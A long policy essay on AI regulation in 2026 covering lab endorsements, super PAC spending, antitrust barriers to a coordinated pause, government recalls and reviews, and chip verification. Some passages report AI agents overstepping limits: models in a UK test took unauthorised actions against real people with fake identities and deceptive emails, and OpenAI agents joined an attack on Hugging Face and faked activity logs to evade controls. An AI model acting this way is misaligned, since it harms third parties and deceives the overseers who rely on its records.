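Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to a rival network of super PACs. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic described the group as one that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". That position matches what the company has told Congress about preemption. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's gift was about a quarter of its funds. In 2025, Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

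| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override the states | Stronger safeguards |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker that Stan cited put the total for all the AI super PACs lower, at $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In its biggest competitive race of the general election, two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million ($4.1 million according to NDTV Profit) on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship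 of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills, to the House. But it lost the most expensive fight between the two networks, the June primary for a House seat in New York. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an opponent of AI laws.

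That race is the most damaging item in OpenAI's record. The company's president was paying for a campaign against an author of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI lists among the laws it has supported. The money was the Brockmans' own, but OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, the Brockmans gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns. Given that spending, a legislator could reasonably doubt a letter of support from OpenAI.

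### What wins a lab's support

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Won amendments, then leaned in favour | Google and Meta critical, Musk in favour |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Had already asked for preemption | Opposed | Lobbyists for Google and Meta in favour |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Sought an alternative way to comply | Endorsed before passage | Meta lobbied against |
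| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Welcomed without audits | Welcomed without audits | Leading the Future campaigned against its co-author |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported before passage | Supported, with amendments | TechNet objected to audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Supported the audits, not the whole bill | Accepts preemption only by a law as strong as its framework | TechNet praised the earlier draft |

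Until 2026, the labs gave weaker bills more support. Anthropic hesitated over SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and came to accept SB 53. The Illinois law is stricter than SB 53, yet both labs backed it. OpenAI says it changed its mind because AI had become more capable. Public anger at the industry was growing over the same months, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

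The desire for federal preemption of state laws explains much of OpenAI's behaviour but little of Anthropic's. OpenAI has repeatedly called for a national standard, while Anthropic helped to fund a campaign against a weak national standard. Critics can still say that Anthropic gains from strict state laws if those laws hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic.

There is better evidence for a simpler version of that suspicion. The bills that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed mostly required things they already did. Both had published safety frameworks before California made them compulsory, and both had let outsiders test their models before Illinois required audits. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to Newsom would have placed no new burden on it. A light burden doesn't guarantee support, however, since Meta had also published a framework and still fought SB 53. And a lab that adopts a precaution because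 it believes in it would also want the law to require it of everyone. To tell whether a lab supports a bill out of conviction or for advantage, one would need a bill that burdens that lab more than its rivals, and neither lab has yet endorsed one that clearly does.

### Tests in the 2027 Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass within months, partly because AI companies would soften their opposition before the 2028 presidential election. If they do, a lab's endorsement of a popular bill in 2027 will be weak evidence that the lab believes in it.

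A letter from OpenAI endorsing the full text of Trahan's bill before the committee votes would be more informative, because OpenAI would be accepting compulsory audits without the uniform national rule it has wanted for two years. If someone proposes an amendment to turn the bill's minimum standard back into a ban on stricter state laws, the labs' letters on that amendment will show how much of their support depended on preemption. Letters from CCIA and TechNet will matter too, because a company can praise a bill while its trade association works to weaken it.

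The threshold may be the most revealing issue for Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 10²⁶ operations, while Anthropic's June framework proposed 10²⁵. If Anthropic wrote to Congress asking for the lower figure, it would be asking for the law to cover any of its own models that fall between the two. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of writing a draft bill with the lower threshold, but publicly endorsing such a bill would count in the company's favour.

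Hearings could test the labs' statements. Wiblin, a podcast host, suggested asking executives under oath what models they are training and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. A lab that wants transparency laws should be able to answer the second question voluntarily.

Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. A lab that publicly asked those Republicans to defy the president would risk losing the goodwill of an administration that has already held back the lab's models once.

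## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it might prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from agreeing to release no stronger model for six months, even if they trusted each other completely. Labs that trust one another may therefore still need the state's help to regulate themselves.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", so a court won't consider the reasons for them. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that slows down alone doesn't violate it.

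In a coordinated pause, rival companies would promise one another to hold back new products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that a court might therefore treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. The labs could cite one helpful precedent, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some things. But labs can build models without each other's help, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

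Safety is an uncertain defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't argue that their industry was too dangerous for competition. A lab comes close to the same argument if it defends an agreement to slow down by saying that competition makes AI development dangerous.

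The labs could reply that they would still compete on price and delay only models that had failed a test. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thought a court might also be more lenient because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. That could also count against the labs, because antitrust law recognises safer products as a benefit to customers, and protecting strangers from an engineered virus is not a benefit to competition. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts, thought the engineers' case arguably rules out balancing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit.

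A lab's lawyers also have to consider the cost of guessing wrong. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and collect the whole sum from any one defendant. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a court decided that a year's slowdown had made the service worth 5% less, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think.

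### From incident reports to limits on training

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places exchanges about specific threats and vulnerabilities on the safer side of the line, and talks about release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation much nearer to it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, by an American law firm, adds limits on computing power and on training runs. Together with Felstead's analysis, they suggest roughly this order:

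| What the labs do together | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law | Very low | The courts protect joint lobbying |
| Share incident reports and software flaws | Low | Resembles the sharing of cyber threats that the agencies accept |
| Test each other's models or do joint safety research | Fairly low | Each lab still decides what to release |
| Write common testing standards | Moderate | A standard can shut out a rival |
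| Exchange release dates and training plans | High | Rivals learn each other's strategy |
| Let one auditor's finding pause several labs | High | One lab's failed test stops another lab's product |
| Agree on release delays or limits on training | Highest | May count as a limit on output |

The auditor in the table comes from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead examined in several versions. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk but also little assurance. A formal agreement among the labs carries the greatest legal risk. The scheme is easier to defend if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, though a court could still infer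 an agreement among the labs from those contracts.

The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause hold also prove to a court that the labs had an agreement. In an assurance game, a lab holds back only if it is confident that its rivals will too. The most direct way to gain that confidence is to ask them about their training plans, which is close to illegal.

Labs can partly avoid this problem by using embedded evaluators. A lab can admit them without consulting a competitor, as Holland & Knight noted, and publish what they find. If rivals read the findings and each decides independently to be more careful, they have made no agreement. Anthropic's promise to follow industry-wide measures once it is confident that others are doing so could work in the same way. But if several labs published matching promises after private talks, a court might well infer that they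 had agreed on them.

European law is no easier, and an American exemption wouldn't protect a lab from it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and names limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The labs would be holding back a hazard rather than a safeguard, but the case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement about technology alone.

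### The request for a waiver

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

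Altman replied that OpenAI need not "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start work, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. Three days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, though he called this his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

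The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust work, said on 17 September that it was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, but "that meeting hasn't been requested" (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is a much larger request than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

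On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that the agreement makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026).

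Endorsing an essay that sets no dates or limits is weak evidence of an agreement. The weeks of private talks that Lehane described might provide better evidence, or they might have covered only security. Even if the case fails, it supports Felstead's warning that lawsuits can deter cooperation that a court might eventually allow.

### Lawyers who see no need for an exemption

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins agreed that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

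This conflicts less with Felstead's view than it first appears to, because Kanter was defending the kinds of cooperation at the top of the table, while Felstead was worried about those at the bottom. Kanter also said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. That may be true of ordinary product safety, but it assumes there is no collective-action problem.

Even for ordinary safety work, the labs have had less guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include clear safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. Another group suggested protecting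 research collaborations below a 25% market share, but this would do little for the leading labs if a court counted their shares together.

### The ways out

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a **business review letter**, which says whether it currently intends to sue over a plan they describe. The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. Either would give labs an easy way to find out how officials view a particular agreement. A favourable letter doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although it might help persuade a judge. Just Security noted that these procedures often take months, which is slow for labs facing an urgent danger. But the agencies can move faster if they want to. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days.

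In 2014 the two agencies issued guidance explaining that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. An article in Lawfare proposed similar guidance for AI, under which the agencies would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Officials can update guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute, but in a private lawsuit guidance has the same weakness as a letter.

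Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that binds the courts. It already gives some protection to research ventures that notify the government, including liability for single rather than triple damages, but the law firm Holland & Knight considered this only partial protection for agreements to slow development. A Senate bill of July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would exempt collaboration against threats to AI security. Its definition of unauthorised access covers theft of model weights, copying a model by systematically querying it, and malicious code. Such an exemption could help labs defend their models without letting them agree to build new ones more slowly.

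Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and participants can cite it as a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that the government couldn't reasonably achieve the aim in a way less harmful to competition. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. Using it to slow AI down would require a broader view of national defence and a president who wanted a slowdown.

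An official's presence at a meeting gives far less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would not excuse them. The signatories of the White House Accord therefore can't rely on it alone to protect agreements they make at their regular meetings.

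If a statute required every frontier lab to stop at a certain capability threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead called this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research would be near the bottom of the table as a private agreement among labs, but would raise little antitrust risk as a legal duty. A mandate would also bind labs that refused to join an agreement, which no exemption can do.

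### Shelter for a cartel

An antitrust exemption could protect a slowdown that makes nobody safer. The labs spend billions of dollars on computing power to compete with each other, so they could profit from agreeing to spend less, and a leading lab could profit from freezing its rivals' progress. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Even if the labs are sincere, the problem remains, because an agreement reached out of fear can keep raising profits after the fear has passed.

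Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 people to vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper competitor. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. A group of leading labs could similarly keep out a rival by choosing a safety test that its model was likely to fail.

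A narrow exemption could reduce the danger. It could cover only written agreements that an agency had approved and published, and expire after a year unless the agency renewed it. It could also forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and let an outside evaluator decide when a delay begins and ends. Smaller developers would need a say in any common test. But the agency would need much of a regulator's expertise to judge all this, so an exemption would save the government less work than its supporters might hope.

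### What would settle the question

A ruling in the subscribers' lawsuit may not help much, because the judge could dismiss the case on the ground that the public endorsements weren't an agreement, without deciding whether safety can justify one. The labs would learn more by sending the Justice Department the text of a specific agreement that states which models it covers, what test triggers a delay and how long the delay can last. If the department refused to approve it, that would show that the law is an obstacle. If the department approved it and the labs still didn't sign, antitrust law would be a less convincing explanation for their failure to slow down together, although the fear of private lawsuits would remain, and only Congress could remove it.

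Woodward said that no lab had asked for a meeting, but he said this only five days after Amodei's essay, so it is weak evidence that the law wasn't the main obstacle. However, Anthropic had been discussing a coordinated pause since June, and it could have used the Justice Department's procedure for reviewing such plans at any time that summer.

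## Whether governments can do better, at home and abroad

An antitrust exemption, a licensed auditor or a speed limit on AI self-improvement would each give officials more power over the labs. Supporters assume that the state will use this power competently and fairly, and that it can regulate every important developer. Much of what happened in 2026 counts against those assumptions.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

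On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable AI models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" that officials would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models to cover, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order ruled out using the review to create a compulsory licence.

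Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much blunter power, export controls. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched off both models for everyone that night.

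Officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

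According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Anthropic had worked with the government to look for weaknesses in Fable before its release, and officials did not object when the company announced its plans. If so, officials either missed a weakness they later considered serious enough for a recall, or changed their minds within days about how serious it was. The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

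In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in phases, starting with a small group of partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder reported that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The full release followed on 9 July, about two weeks later.

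These interventions were fast. No legislature could have taken a model off the market in an evening, and a government might one day need to do that. But speed helps only if officials have correctly identified the danger, and here they seem to have had no agreed test and no single office in charge. The review was also less voluntary than Trump's order suggested, because a lab that had just seen Anthropic lose its best products would think hard before refusing a request.

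The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the export controls as punishment. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility wasn't the only motive. Still, OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, whereas Anthropic received an order after release, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout.

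Anthropic may be partly responsible for this. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps advertising its model as a weapon should expect officials to treat it as one. When labs warn about their models to win support for a law, they can't control which officials believe them or which existing powers those officials use in response.

So the lack of a federal safety law in 2026 left officials free to improvise restrictions on the labs. Anthropic responded to the recall by repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

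### Rules that only some labs have seen

On 4 August the White House showed its draft review framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the text. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

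What is known about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Labs would submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and several parts of the administration would share the review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where even the lab's own staff would have limited access. This restriction would limit the internal use of unreleased models, which pre-release testing usually misses, but only for 30 days and only if the lab volunteered.

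Smaller labs and developers of open-weight models complained that they had little say. They fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, an advantage they can't earn if their models don't qualify for review. But being excluded also spares them a possible month's delay, which could help them catch up. The exclusion is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

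There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, as Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would. But publishing the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the appeals process wouldn't help cheats or hackers. A lab that can't read the rules can't tell whether officials are applying them equally to its rivals, so secrecy adds a new kind of distrust to what the labs already have.

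Government testers can also have accidents. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government evaluators, gave two American models internet access and turned off key safeguards to measure their hacking skills. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reported. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute disclosed what had happened and began building better controls, but its experience suggests that moving dangerous tests from labs to governments doesn't make the tests safe.

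### What California and Europe have enforced

California's SB 53 faced its first big test in the summer of 2026, and the state decided that the law didn't apply. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. Under the law, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

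SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. However, the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state's reading may not be the only possible one, because the statute excludes evaluations designed to bring out the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. A bolder regulator might have argued that the faked logs were covered, though it would also have had to show that they revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

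Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public learned about the attack from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI had let in. Those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. An investigation by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could go further because he can demand records.

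Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nobody can test that now, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not require.

California reacted quickly. On 18 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward some deadlines in the state's new auditor laws by about a year. He also asked experts how to strengthen the existing rules and raised the possibility of placing state-approved evaluators inside the labs, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But the auditor laws don't require any lab to get an audit.

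Europe's record is too short to judge. The European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August, and cases of this size are slow. The Commission fined the German carmakers in 2021, nearly three years after it opened its formal investigation of them.

Governments can postpone legal deadlines, as the EU did with its AI Act. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images, and that ban began to apply this month. A company that had prepared early for the high-risk rules paid costs that its slower rivals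 could postpone. The delay doesn't affect frontier labs' duties, but it gives them a reason to wonder whether the next deadline will also be postponed.

### Labs outside the law's reach

A US law wouldn't bind a lab in Beijing or recall a model that people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends largely on how far behind the foreign labs are.

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka wrote in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's October report on the launch. No American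 law required Moonshot to accept that loss of capability, but the model still has strong hacking skills, and anyone has been able to download it since 4 November.

China is much further behind in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it fits Epoch's explanation that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that even Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

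American policy has not consistently protected this advantage. Lau and colleagues reported that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. It took the department until 16 November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Ball found it hard to understand an administration that would sell advanced chips to China while barring Britons from Anthropic's best models.

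Theft could shrink the gap further. Wiblin thought it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing model weights from American labs. If so, China is not as far behind as the lag between public models suggests.

An American law can influence foreign labs that want American customers. Altman has proposed an international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to models and markets as leverage, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. A lab that wanted to sell in member countries would have to accept the forum's rules. This leverage would have much less effect on a developer that gives its weights away or sells mainly at home.

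### Talking to Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, have begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

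An incident channel is useful even between rivals who distrust each other, because each side wants to know whether a cyberattack came from the other's government or from an AI system that escaped its developer. The channel doesn't oblige either side to slow AI development.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further. On 30 November he said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China and the United States are both G20 members, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most. However, the group usually works by consensus and can't punish a member, which makes binding limits unlikely. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. If other governments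 reason the same way, each could wait for the others to act, much as the labs do.

### What inspectors would have to check

Two states that agreed to limit training would each need to know that the other was complying. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommended developing the technology to verify this now, because it would take too long to invent once an agreement became urgent. They weren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might do it badly.

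Yonadav Shavit described one possible system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

1. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form an inspector can check later.
2. A developer keeps enough of a record of each training run to prove which run produced a given snapshot.
3. Inspectors track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

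Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 2% of a country's declared chips, a random check of 200 chips with snapshots from the time of the run would have a 98% chance of including at least one chip used in it. But if the run used only undeclared chips, checking declared ones would never find it. The chip count is therefore the most important part of the system, and smuggling directly threatens it.

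A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because governments could hide smaller training runs more easily. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, while a run of 10²⁵ would need only about 2,900. But as training methods improve, inspectors looking only for enormous runs would miss more of the capable models. They would also find it hard to enforce Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait before a lab uses a new model for research, because they would have to see what the model was doing as well as how the lab had trained it.

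States have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could measure missiles at the gates, but a model's weights can leave a data centre over a cable. AI inspectors would therefore need to go inside, and the host would worry about espionage. Checks that show whether a training run broke the rules without revealing the model would reduce that worry, but engineers still have to make them hard to fool.

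### The votes in Washington

A federal law faces different obstacles. These are the margins in the Congress that meets in January 2027, using the Democrats' minimum number of House seats:

| Step | Votes needed | Seats Democrats hold | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
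| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators looks realistic. Wiblin named Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have pushed for action on AI. Lau and colleagues reported that a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members and that one of its three chairs is a Republican. Finding 11 senators and 31 representatives to defy Trump would be much harder, and a bill weak enough to attract them might not do much.

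Most Americans support AI regulation. According to figures Wiblin cited without naming a pollster, four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, as do almost 80% of Republicans. He also reported that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but that question combined safety with electricity bills and local building disputes. People who support safety rules in general may also disagree about a rule that lets a Chinese lab catch up.

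Supporters of a law can get around a veto by attaching its provisions to bills the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. The leaders of both parties in the House have already backed adding chip export restrictions to this year's version. Wiblin suggested using such bills to fund the federal office that would probably regulate AI, which would also help with the shortage of expertise. Supporters could also write the White House Accord's steps into law. Trump would find it awkward to veto a requirement to hire an outside auditor after signing a document that allowed for one.

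If Congress doesn't act, the states may. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A serious accident could also quickly change how Congress votes. Wiblin expected legislation passed after such an accident to be angrier and less careful, and urged supporters to draft good bills beforehand.

### When a national law helps anyway

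A national law can do some good even if every foreign lab ignores it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one another's closest competitors, and all three are subject to American law. A lab that races mainly because it distrusts the other two could slow down once the law bound them, provided foreign labs were far enough behind.

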